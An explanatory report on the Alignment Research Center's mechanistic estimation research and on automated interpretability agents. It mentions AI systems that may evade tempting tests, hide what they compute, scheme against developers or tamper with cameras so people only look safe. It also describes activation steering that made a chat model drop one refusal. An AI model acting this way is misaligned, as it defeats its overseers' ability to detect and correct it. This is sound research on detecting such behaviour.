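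This matters beyond one estimator because violeta published a list of 69 rejected ideas, each with the measurement that ruled it out. Such a list can save other people weeks of work, but a wrong entry may discourage them from trying a good idea. Claude wrote the list and advised readers to treat every figure in the text, including its own, as unverified until someone had recalculated it from the raw data.

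The list also includes a quick way to screen ideas by comparing the squared bias a method adds with the variance it removes. For example, at the full compute budget, a method that reduces the variance of violeta's estimator by 3.2% is worth using only if it adds a squared bias of less than about 9 × 10⁻⁹. One candidate reduced the variance by 44%, but the squared bias it added was about 2,000 times the variance it removed.

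Another of violeta's tests checked whether the estimator's error would keep falling with more samples or level off. Several curves fitted the results for three sample sizes but implied different answers. Before running a fourth, larger test, violeta recorded what each curve predicted, which made it impossible to choose a curve to suit the result. The curve that never levels off predicted an error of 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, and two curves that do predicted 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. The measured error was 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, closest to the first of these predictions.

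Wrong measurements seem to have been common even among careful entrants. trim_qewas recorded 396 findings, and 113 of them corrected earlier conclusions. Several entrants had reported that using the third cumulants to calculate the final average made it less accurate. amalgonim traced some of these reports to a wrong sign in the usual formula. With the right sign and true cumulants, the error fell by about a factor of ten, as the census describes. Two teams still disagree about how much it helps to add the last of the 129 bases to the fixed set of sampling directions. Team Puffi measured a 19% reduction in error, and ely2sh about 0.9%.

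Random noise may explain some disagreements like this. ely2sh found that rotating the same set of directions could change the error on a single network by a factor of three to five. ely2sh therefore tested 16 fixed rotations on each of 400 networks, kept half of the networks untouched until the end, and set the criteria for success in advance.

### Is it mechanistic, and can a person learn from it?

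An estimator that passes these checks is accurate using the stated amount of compute, which is enough to win a score prize. The prize for the best algorithmic contribution depends on what ARC can learn from the method. ARC planned to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and choose the one whose new mechanistic ideas improved most on known methods. A sampling method can still be of interest if it relies on a novel observation about the problem's structure. Code written by a language model can also be of interest if someone can decipher it.

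ARC does not object to machine-written code as such. But when code is opaque, nobody knows which idea to carry over to the next problem, even if the code works on this one. ARC may skip an entry if it notices dubious claims that the entrant has not labelled as unchecked.

Because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, deciding whether an estimator qualifies takes judgement. Pepper's estimator is a borderline case under Winer's working definition, which rules out assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It seems mechanistic in that it never runs the network it is analysing on any inputs, but its corrections come from training on 499,000 other random networks, whose average activations Pepper had measured by sampling. The estimator therefore relies on a new network resembling those. This assumption is safe in this contest, where all the networks come from the same distribution,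 but it might fail for a trained network.

Pepper also raises the possibility that, at 32 layers, an accurate mechanistic estimator would need a summary about as complex as a large collection of samples, in which case the whole approach would amount to re-deriving Monte Carlo.

People can also be wrong about why an estimator works. ely2sh used a set of sampling directions that was supposed to be accurate because it averaged every polynomial of degree five or less exactly. When ely2sh checked the set, one of the 129 bases was missing, so it did not have this property. Adding the missing basis made less than 1% difference, so the original explanation was wrong, which could not be seen from the score. ely2sh then looked for another explanation, which led to the theorem about mutually unbiased bases.

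### When there is no reference value

Every check on an estimator's accuracy requires knowing the right answer, unlike counting its operations or reading its code. The contest's reference values are themselves estimates from sampling because, as AIcrowd notes, there is no exact formula. Plain sampling has a squared error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ after 65,000 runs, so after a billion runs it should be around 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Two entrants' estimates of the reference's error are somewhat higher, at 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. When an estimator's error is close to the reference's, it is hard to tell whether an improved score reflects a better estimate of the true average or a better match to the reference's random errors. The reference was accurate enough for all the documented methods.

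Random sampling is not a reliable reference for rare behaviour. Suppose a network does something harmful on one input in a trillion. A billion random runs have a 99.9% chance of never showing it. The reference value would then be zero, which could not distinguish an accurate estimate of one in a trillion from an estimate a thousand times too low. Measuring the true probability to within about 10% would take around 100 occurrences, and so about 100 trillion runs. ARC calls sampling "essentially useless" for probabilities well below one divided by the number of samples.

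ARC would ultimately like to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Besides the problem of rarity, a highly intelligent system may not fall for tests designed to tempt it into bad behaviour, as ARC points out. In that case even a huge number of tests could give the wrong reference value, and the contest's checks would then approve an estimator that agreed with the tests and reject one that was right.

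Cumulant propagation makes a stated approximation at each layer, and a person can judge whether that approximation is reasonable without knowing the final answer. This is a good reason to prefer it to a method built from fitted constants that nobody can derive, but it is weak evidence that a particular estimate is right. The derivation is the same for 4 layers as for 32, and only comparison with sampling showed how badly the method does at 32. If a search also chose which facts to give the estimator, those facts may be cherry-picked.

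Another response is to test the estimator on smaller networks or more common events, where sampling does give a reference value. Henry's reply to keenanpepper gives an idea of how far such results carry over. It compares plain sampling with cumulant propagation that tracks only means and covariances, using the same number of operations for both. The table shows the squared error of cumulant propagation divided by that of sampling, so a value below 1 means cumulant propagation is more accurate.

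| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

In networks with four layers, cumulant propagation is far more accurate than sampling at every width. At 32 layers, its error is about three times that of sampling in the narrowest networks and about a third of it in the widest. A single small test can therefore make cumulant propagation look better or worse than it would at full size. Testing a range of sizes is much more informative, because the ratio of the two errors changes fairly steadily with width and depth, so the trend can be extended to larger networks. For random networks, this is probably the strongest evidence available without a reference value at full size. It is weaker for trained networks, because a large model may have learned to do things that no smaller version does, and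 the trend would then not carry over.

A proof needs no reference value, and would be the strongest response if it covered the right statement. So far, the proofs from the contest cover narrower statements. Jonah Butterbaugh submitted a version of covariance propagation that certifies its calculation each time it runs. According to the census, its error was 340 times that of sampling with the same budget. The certificate seems to guarantee that the program did the calculation correctly, but not the calculation's assumption that the values inside the network are normally distributed. Heraty's theorem about the best fixed set of sampling directions comes with a proof that a computer can check. But Heraty derived the theorem after submitting the entry, and it leaves out the part of the program that skips neurons, so by Heraty's account it doesn't explain the entry's score.

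Short proofs about a specific network give loose bounds, as Gross and colleagues found. It is easier to prove that a method works well on average over random networks, as Wu and colleagues did for wide networks with polynomial activation functions. Such a theorem applies to networks too large to sample properly, but the method can still fail on unusual networks, and training can produce networks that would almost never arise by chance.

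## Finding explanations for trained networks

An estimator designed for random networks may fail on a trained one, so ARC proposes giving the estimator information about what training has added. ARC calls this information "advice" and writes G_m(X | advice) for the resulting estimate of X with compute budget m. Gradient descent would find the advice while the network trains.

Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center breaks the plan into four steps:

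1. Watch training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice.
3. Give the estimator the advice, along with a description of the inputs the network will meet.
4. Estimate how often the network would do something unacceptable, and train it to bring the estimate down.

For example, if training gradually made one signal in the network equal to the product of ten others, the advice could point to this relation and record its strength as it grew. Each training step changes the weights a little, and the search would adjust the advice to match.

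The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for limiting the advice to a constant multiple of the length of the weights. First, gradient descent has to work out how to adjust every number in the advice, and this should take no longer than working out how to adjust the weights. Second, a network with far more independent structure than weights would be an outrageous coincidence.

### Why the search runs during training

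Analysing a network after training would be more convenient, but ARC does not rely on this because of an idea from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals essentially nothing beyond its outputs. Strictly, this "indistinguishability obfuscation" means that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour the scrambled code came from. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had watched it take shape before the scrambling would not have this problem.

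This worst-case argument doesn't show that gradient descent scrambles networks in practice. Gross and colleagues, for instance, worked out from the finished weights how their small transformers find the largest number. But ARC wants estimates that hold up even if a network has learned to hide what it is doing, and Winer believes this requires watching the network train.

Watching also keeps the advice up to date with what the network learns. Suppose a model discovers a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and people don't know about the second effect. Under the Alignment Research Center's plan, the advice would incorporate this fact when the model learned it, so the estimator could use it to detect the danger.

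Someone has to run the search from the start of training, which is difficult in practice. Matolcsi notes that a company might keep building on a base model it trained years earlier, in which case ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch. Much of a language model's training also goes into predicting the next word of ordinary text, before it is trained for any specific task, so the advice from this phase has to be general enough to help explain whatever the model does later.

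### What the advice might look like

ARC hasn't settled on a format for advice, but its best guess is some kind of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, while the shortest program for a million random bits is about a million bits long. A network's weights are also a string, and any unusual property they have makes a shorter program possible.

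The shortest program is not necessarily useful, though. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly. But the program would have to repeat the whole training run, which is far too slow for an estimator. Winer therefore suggests that the advice could be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

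Kolmogorov complexity also counts randomness, which needs no explanation. A related measure called sophistication is meant to count only the structure. It is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string looks like a randomly chosen member. For instance, writing each of 500 random bits twice gives a string with a complexity of a little over 500 bits. But a very short program describes the set of all strings with doubled bits, and this string looks like a randomly chosen member of that set, so its sophistication is tiny.

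For a network, this would mean describing a distribution from which its weights are a typical draw. If the advice recorded that the neurons in a layer come in identical pairs but are otherwise random, the estimator could treat the network as a random network with paired neurons. ARC already knows how to handle some random networks, so this could turn a hard problem into a more familiar one. Both measures are uncomputable in their basic form because they allow programs to run for any length of time, but versions with a time limit are computable.

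In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman describes a more specific plan. The first step is to build an estimator that needs no advice for programs that can't be compressed efficiently. A program can be compressed efficiently if a much shorter program can quickly rebuild and run it, and in that case the shorter program is the advice. The estimator checks that the shorter program is a compression of the original, then analyses it instead. This relies on the hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes the program compressible. Neyman was unsure whether a search running alongside training would have time to find the compressed version.

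ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights, in 2025, used a different kind of advice. The network has one very wide hidden layer, and gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights, leaving the first random. Ordinary cumulant propagation is unreliable for trained weights, so Neyman writes the input to the final activation function as a polynomial in the network's inputs. The advice is a set of tables of the polynomial's coefficients. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the tables fit within the length limit, and ARC believes a search could learn them during training.

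The estimator then has to add up an infinite series of products of these tables. It can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. ARC had made only partial progress on layers that are large but not enormous, and even a complete solution would cover just one trained layer.

### Does every behaviour have an explanation?

ARC's plan depends on two bets, which Christiano sets out in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which is a version of the no-coincidence principle. For example, simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or an algorithm expected to solve 1% of random logic puzzles might solve 99%. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood what was happening well enough for their calculations to roughly agree with the experiment. On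 this view, neural networks are different only because they are more complex.

Mathematics mostly supports this. According to Matolcsi, ARC examined many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture, the claim that for every multiple of four, there is a square table of that size filled with +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple reason. If ARC's first bet is right, either the conjecture is false or there is a simple reason nobody has found.

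This record also reflects a selection effect. People tend to study phenomena they have some hope of understanding, and they have sometimes spent centuries on them. Gradient descent selects networks for performance, whether or not anyone can understand them. Christiano nevertheless considers the first bet very likely to succeed.

### Can a search find the explanation in time?

The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano calls this much riskier and gives it a less than 50% chance of being true.

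ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an earlier version of the argument. With a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding an explanation is a well-posed search problem. If the explanation also has no more parameters than the network, searching for it should be no harder than searching for the network. For example, finding a particular string of N bits by random guessing takes about 2ᴺ guesses, so an explanation no longer than the network takes no more guesses to find than the network does.

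Real training improves a network in small steps, so the argument has to hold at each step. If a small change to the weights improves the network, a similarly small change to the explanation should be enough to account for the improvement. ARC thought it very plausible that an argument that worked for this kind of local search would extend to gradient descent, but had not shown this.

The assumption about size is wrong in general, because an explanation can be larger than the system it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to a fixed rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for some regularity on the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells.

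ARC's answer uses gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders can only cause a noticeable regularity if they often appear by chance in the simulation, so a search that examines as many random cells as the simulation does should find them just as quickly. The revised claim is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the network and running it. When ARC proposed this, it had neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument for the claim.

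The argument compares the sizes of two searches, but gradient descent also needs a path of gradual improvements. In the surprise accounting example, an essential step towards the full explanation of a 15-gate circuit lowered the score by only 0.08 bits. A search could easily miss such a step, even if the final explanation is short. The argument also assumes a formal definition of a good explanation, which ARC doesn't have yet.

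One commenter on *Returning to ARC* called the plan a bet on P = NP, the claim that any solution that is quick to check is also quick to find. Christiano replied that the two are not really related. For example, if someone multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, recovering the primes may be very hard, but anyone who watched the multiplication already knows them. ARC similarly plans to watch the network being trained.

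If the second bet fails, there may be a deeper problem. Suppose an AI system can predict the results of two kinds of action, one that keeps people safe and one that tampers with the cameras so that people only look safe. ARC hopes that such a system can also tell the two kinds apart, and it sees this hope as very similar to the hope that explanations can be found. If no efficient method could tell them apart, even perfectly labelled examples would not be enough to train a system to report which was which.

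Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. *Returning to ARC* defines these goals as follows:

- ARC can find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work for networks trained on real-world data.
- The resulting estimates are as accurate as ARC wants, including on questions that sampling can't answer.

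The figure is lower than the odds of the second bet partly because all three have to happen in time. Matolcsi reported that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, while his own estimate was about 0%. Christiano also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### Matolcsi's objections and the 2026 replies

Matolcsi worried most about what an explanation may take for granted. If "Obama" following "Barack" counts as a brute fact, the model's good behaviour might count as one too.

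Christiano replies that an explanation may assume only facts about the data. This reply relies on a preference for simple facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple enough to store in a tiny part of the model's weights. The fact that a certain model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should look for simpler facts from which the behaviour follows. Sometimes there are none. For example, if the data are the inputs and outputs of a random function, an explanation can only list them.

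This answers the objection for purely computational systems, where ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling something a brute fact. For models trained on real data, ARC has only a plan for answering it. Christiano expects that ARC could test this plan fairly quickly, but only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

Matolcsi objected that a search might run out of compute before it explained anything related to deception. One idea at ARC was to build a slow but trustworthy detector of catastrophic actions, then trace its alarms back to the parts of the network responsible. According to Matolcsi, nobody had a method for tracing them.

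Another defence, raised in the discussion of Matolcsi's post, is that gradient descent already determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from something more general, so the search for explanations could follow the same division. Matolcsi replied that this division depends on what improves performance, whereas the search would have to explain any scheming (secretly working against the developers) even if the scheming did nothing for performance, while leaving out countless other irrelevant details.

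In the 2026 version, the search no longer has to pick out the important parts of the network's structure, because the advice is meant to cover all the structure the network has learned. If this works, the advice would also cover any scheming that training produced. But explaining everything is a larger task than explaining the important parts, and whether it is practical depends on the second bet. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps.

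Another objection, not yet fully answered, is that explanations may rely too heavily on goals. People often explain events by someone's goals, for instance by saying that a shop has food because competent staff want to keep the shelves full. Matolcsi expects that explanations of AI behaviour will need some steps like this, but too many would be dangerous. If an AI system guards a diamond, the explanation "it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" fits both honest guarding and tampering with the cameras.

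ARC's newer standard seems to rule out this shortcut for the network's own goals, since the explanation has to cover how the network pursues them. It doesn't settle how much an explanation may rely on the goals of people or other AI systems that the network deals with. Christiano's reply covers only the case where an AI system builds another one, and he agrees that nobody can be sure the new system is aligned in that case.

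### AlgZoo: trained networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Each performs a simple task on inputs with a known distribution, so an explanation doesn't have to assume any facts about the outside world. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each.

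The smallest one ARC analysed reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC used what it learned from this network to construct a perfect version by hand, which works as follows:

1. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀).
2. After the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
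3. If the first neuron is positive, x₀ is smaller. If the second is positive, x₁ is smaller.

For the inputs 2 and 1, the neurons hold 2 and 0, then 0 and 1, so the network correctly picks the second position.

The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two outputs is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, the network always answers correctly. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. This slightly tilts the line where the network switches its answer, so the network is wrong on a thin sliver of inputs. The sliver contains about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

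ARC also scored the explanation with surprise accounting. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing a₀ and a₁ in the four regions adds 4, and their near-equality in the other two adds about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly as much selection as training applied, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The larger networks are much harder:

| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
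|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions it had to check. Checking regions is impractical for the 432-parameter network because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC looked for what individual neurons compute. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raised that maximum. These two neurons and three others compute maxima that each leave out one number.

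With this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one. ARC still can't predict the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC has not worked out, and its descriptions of the first five are approximate, with errors that matter more as the neurons get more complex. A person can therefore understand enough of a network to design a better one without having a heuristic explanation of it.

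ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than sampling would give using the same compute. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights, which changes the accuracy, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the network. It would consider success a major breakthrough.

Some readers took up the challenge. One found that the activations of four neurons closely fit a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another described how the network distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from those where it comes second. Someone asked the second reader to estimate the accuracy, and pointed out that this would require deducing the correlations from the weights, not just observing them.

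In August 2026, Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. This seems to conflict with the explanations found for the two smallest networks. He was probably applying a stricter standard. ARC is looking for a general method that scales as well as training does, and people worked out those two explanations by hand. ARC described this kind of analysis as mainly a warm-up.

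An entrant in the white-box contest replied to Christiano, claiming to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. The code is private, and the AI model Fable wrote the summary of the results, which gives an accuracy of 0.953019 and zero difference from the sampled value. The zero difference is a reason for doubt, because a sampled value contains random error and should differ slightly from the exact one, unless both calculations used the same inputs. Even a correct figure for one network would not meet the challenge, which is about average error for a given amount of compute.

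As of mid-November 2026, Winer's overview was the latest post on the ARC blog, and there seems to be no public announcement that anyone has met the challenge.

A commenter suggested chess programs as a step between these tiny networks and language models. The rules of chess completely define the programs' inputs, but Christiano expects explaining them to be about as hard as explaining a language model. Predicting how often a program beats a given opponent also requires explaining the opponent. If the opponent is a neural network, gradient descent would have to find that explanation too. If people wrote the opponent's code, they would have to write part of the explanation by hand. ARC conjectures that this is not much harder than designing the opponent was.

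### Real-world inputs

The contest and AlgZoo both use inputs from a known normal distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of requests people send to a chatbot. For example, counting is the only way to find the share of users who want help with homework. ARC therefore plans to learn the distribution of inputs from samples, then analyse the network mechanistically on that distribution.

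This seems to conflict with its rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The Alignment Research Center justifies the exception by arguing that training favours weights that look good, but nothing similar shapes the world that produces the inputs, unless someone has deliberately planted misleading data.

Winer's simplest case is an input x that follows a normal distribution with a known variance but an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network outputs 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average output is 0.00135. With 1,000 samples, there are two ways to estimate it:

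- Run the network on every sample and average the outputs. The typical error is 0.0012, almost as large as the answer.
- Use the samples to estimate the mean of x, then calculate how often a normal variable with that mean is above 3. The typical error is about 0.00014, or 10% of the answer.

The second method is better because every sample helps estimate the mean, while only one or two of the 1,000 are likely to be above 3. But the method depends on x being normal. If extreme values are more common than the normal distribution predicts, the estimate will be too low, and the samples may contain too few of them to reveal the problem.

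For text or images, the description of the inputs would have to be a learned model, such as a network that turns random noise into realistic examples. ARC would then have to explain that model too, which also learned from real data. In the 2025 discussion of Matolcsi's objections, one participant said that this just moves the problem to another model.

The same problem arises when an AI system uses outside tools such as code execution or web search, because an explanation of its success has to include facts about how well those tools work. Matolcsi never understood how ARC could explain the real success rate while including only as much about the world as the model knows. Christiano's answer is to learn whatever facts about the environment are needed to predict the model's performance in training, for example that a calculator gives correct answers. Those facts should include at least everything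 the model could have learned about its environment. His approach also raises the question of effort again, because someone has to decide which facts about the data are worth modelling.

ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs. Winer says the problem has recently turned into a series of bounded technical questions that ARC has not got around to. Christiano feels fairly good about this part of the plan. He thinks that if ARC fails here, it will probably also fail to explain networks in fully defined settings such as a Python interpreter.

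## Having AI agents explain networks in words, and testing what they say

ARC can't yet automatically explain trained networks with even a few hundred weights. Most interpretability researchers instead explain parts of a network in words, which they already do for the largest language models. A large model has too many parts for people to study one by one, so AI systems now write many of these explanations. Explanations that sound right can still be wrong, and testing them has turned out to be harder than writing them.

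### Scoring a sentence by what it predicts

In 2023, OpenAI published an automatic method for explaining single neurons in a language model. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that activate the neuron strongly, together with the neuron's activation at each word, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then gets only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each word.
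3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if the explanation doesn't help.

For example, suppose a neuron fires on vehicles, but GPT-4 explains it as "words about the sea". In "The boat left the harbour", the real activations are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and the predicted ones are 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, which gives a correlation of 0.61. If the test also includes "The bus left the station", where the neuron fires on "bus" but the explanation predicts no activation, the correlation drops to 0.38. The score therefore depends on which texts the test uses. The correct explanation, "vehicles", scores 1 on both sentences.

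OpenAI ran the method on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Over 1,000 neurons, or roughly 1 in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than the ones people wrote.

A high score shows only a correlation, so the explanation could still fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The score also doesn't show how the neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences, and the same explanation would fit both.

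The scores are low partly because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore switched to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites the activations in one layer as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list, and many of these features match a recognisable concept. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* extends automatic explanation to SAE features and adds five new ways to score the explanations.

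It is unclear whether features are a better choice than single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose useful neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with them worked about as well as using trained methods.

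### InterpAgent: propose, test and revise

OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Interpretability agents, which are language models with tools for running experiments, do this over several rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one such agent, InterpAgent.

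InterpAgent first looks for features worth explaining. If a user asks about Spanish, it runs Spanish and other prompts through the model and tests which features are reliably more active on the Spanish ones. This produces many candidates. A language model then screens them and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. To explain a feature, InterpAgent does the following:

1. It starts from a label that a language model wrote after seeing the texts that activate the feature most.
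2. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all.
3. It ranks the competing labels on seven metrics and averages the ranks.
4. It looks at where the best labels did badly, writes revised ones and repeats the test, usually for up to four or five rounds.
5. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as having more than one meaning.

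For instance, the first label for one feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels all described the texts as informal French, which was the main thing the feature responded to.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often a revised label ranked above the first one:

| Language model | Features tested | First label ranked best | A revised label ranked best |
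|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that revision consistently helps, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Each feature had one first label and up to four revised ones. With four revised labels, a random ranking would put one of them first 80% of the time. With Gemini and Claude, revised labels came first about that often, and with GPT-4o mini they did so less often. But revised labels often resemble each other, and near-copies would come first by chance less often than four unrelated labels would, so the figures don't show that revision is useless either. Comparing only the first label with the last one would be a fairer test.

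The ranking also depends heavily on language models, because four of the seven metrics rely on their judgement. For one of these metrics, a language model is shown a text that activates the feature, with one or two random words highlighted, and is asked whether, according to the label, those words are responsible for the activation. Every "yes" counts in the label's favour. But random words are often irrelevant, so a vague label may score higher than a precise one.

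InterpAgent can also intervene in the network. In one demonstration, it looked for a feature related to explosives and pushed a small chat model's activations strongly in the opposite direction. The model stopped refusing a sensitive request, but it still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illicit request. This suggests that the feature helps cause that particular refusal, although this is only one published example.

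### An agent that explains circuits

A circuit is a group of attention heads and MLPs that together perform a task. A well-known one in GPT-2 performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", it makes the model continue with "Mary". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains what each part of such a circuit does.

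The agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.1, gets 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's parts. It studies one part at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments. It has three main tools:

- Attention patterns show which earlier words a head is drawing on.
- The logit lens shows which next word the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer.
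- Activation patching replaces a part's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the prediction changes.

For example, the agent could run a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink to John. If copying one head's output from that run makes the model answer "John" to the original prompt, the head probably carries information about who receives the drink. The agent also writes its own prompts, such as one in which a company sends a proposal to a client, to check whether a head that seemed to track people also works for organisations. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped parts with similar functions and described each group.

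Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits of 8 to 64 attention heads that people had already analysed. Another model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones, and the agent's score was the share of descriptions that GPT-5 matched correctly. The agent did fairly well, but it didn't consistently reproduce the published analyses.

Surprisingly, a much simpler system did about as well as the agent. In this "one-shot" version, Claude received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one go. By this measure, designing its own experiments didn't reliably help the agent. Haklay and colleagues think this is partly because the measure is based only on the final answer, not on how carefully the agent tested its ideas.

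### When published explanations are a poor answer key

Testing whether an agent's explanation matches published work needs no new human labour, but the published explanation may be wrong or incomplete, so an accurate answer could lose points. For example, one earlier analysis described a head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time.

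Claude may also have seen the answer in its training data. When the researchers asked it to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. This would have been easy to miss, because Claude didn't mention recognising the task while working, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes. For other tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

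To see how much Claude relied on the experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so Claude was using the data and not only its memory. With less noise, performance hardly changed. Claude may have recovered the real pattern despite the noise, or it may have used its memory to make up for what the noise obscured.

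Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, you should be able to swap their weights without changing the model's predictions much. They swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and used the size of the change as the distance between them. They checked whether heads a system had grouped together were closer to each other than to the rest. If a head is on average 0.2 from its own group and 0.5 from the nearest other group, its score is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. A head that is closer to another group gets a negative score.

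Average scores over the five circuits tested were in these ranges:

| Source of the groups | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| One-shot system | −0.09 to 0.02 |
| Agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Published analyses | 0.02 to 0.21 |

Both automatic systems found some real structure, but less than people did. The test can't be memorised in the same way, and it is useful for choosing the best of several runs. However, it only measures whether the heads are grouped correctly, so a system that grouped them correctly but described their function wrongly would get the same score. Even the published groups don't score very high, so either the groups or the distance measure must be quite rough.

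### Finding a feature unaided

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tests how well ten agents do a small piece of interpretability research without human help. In each of 20 tasks, the agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text or earnings reports, and has to find which of 131,072 features in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT best represents it. The agent writes its own test texts, sees which features they activate, and can continue as long as it likes before submitting one feature.

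A program compares the submitted feature with one that human experts chose, using texts the agent hasn't seen. It gives three scores:

- Rank measures how prominent the feature is among all the features active on texts about the concept. The score is 100 × 2E/(A + E), where E is the expert feature's average position and A is the agent's. If the expert feature is 2nd on average and the agent's is 98th, the agent scores 4.
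- Activation measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including confusing ones such as an English text about Portuguese. It is 100 for perfect separation and 0 for chance.
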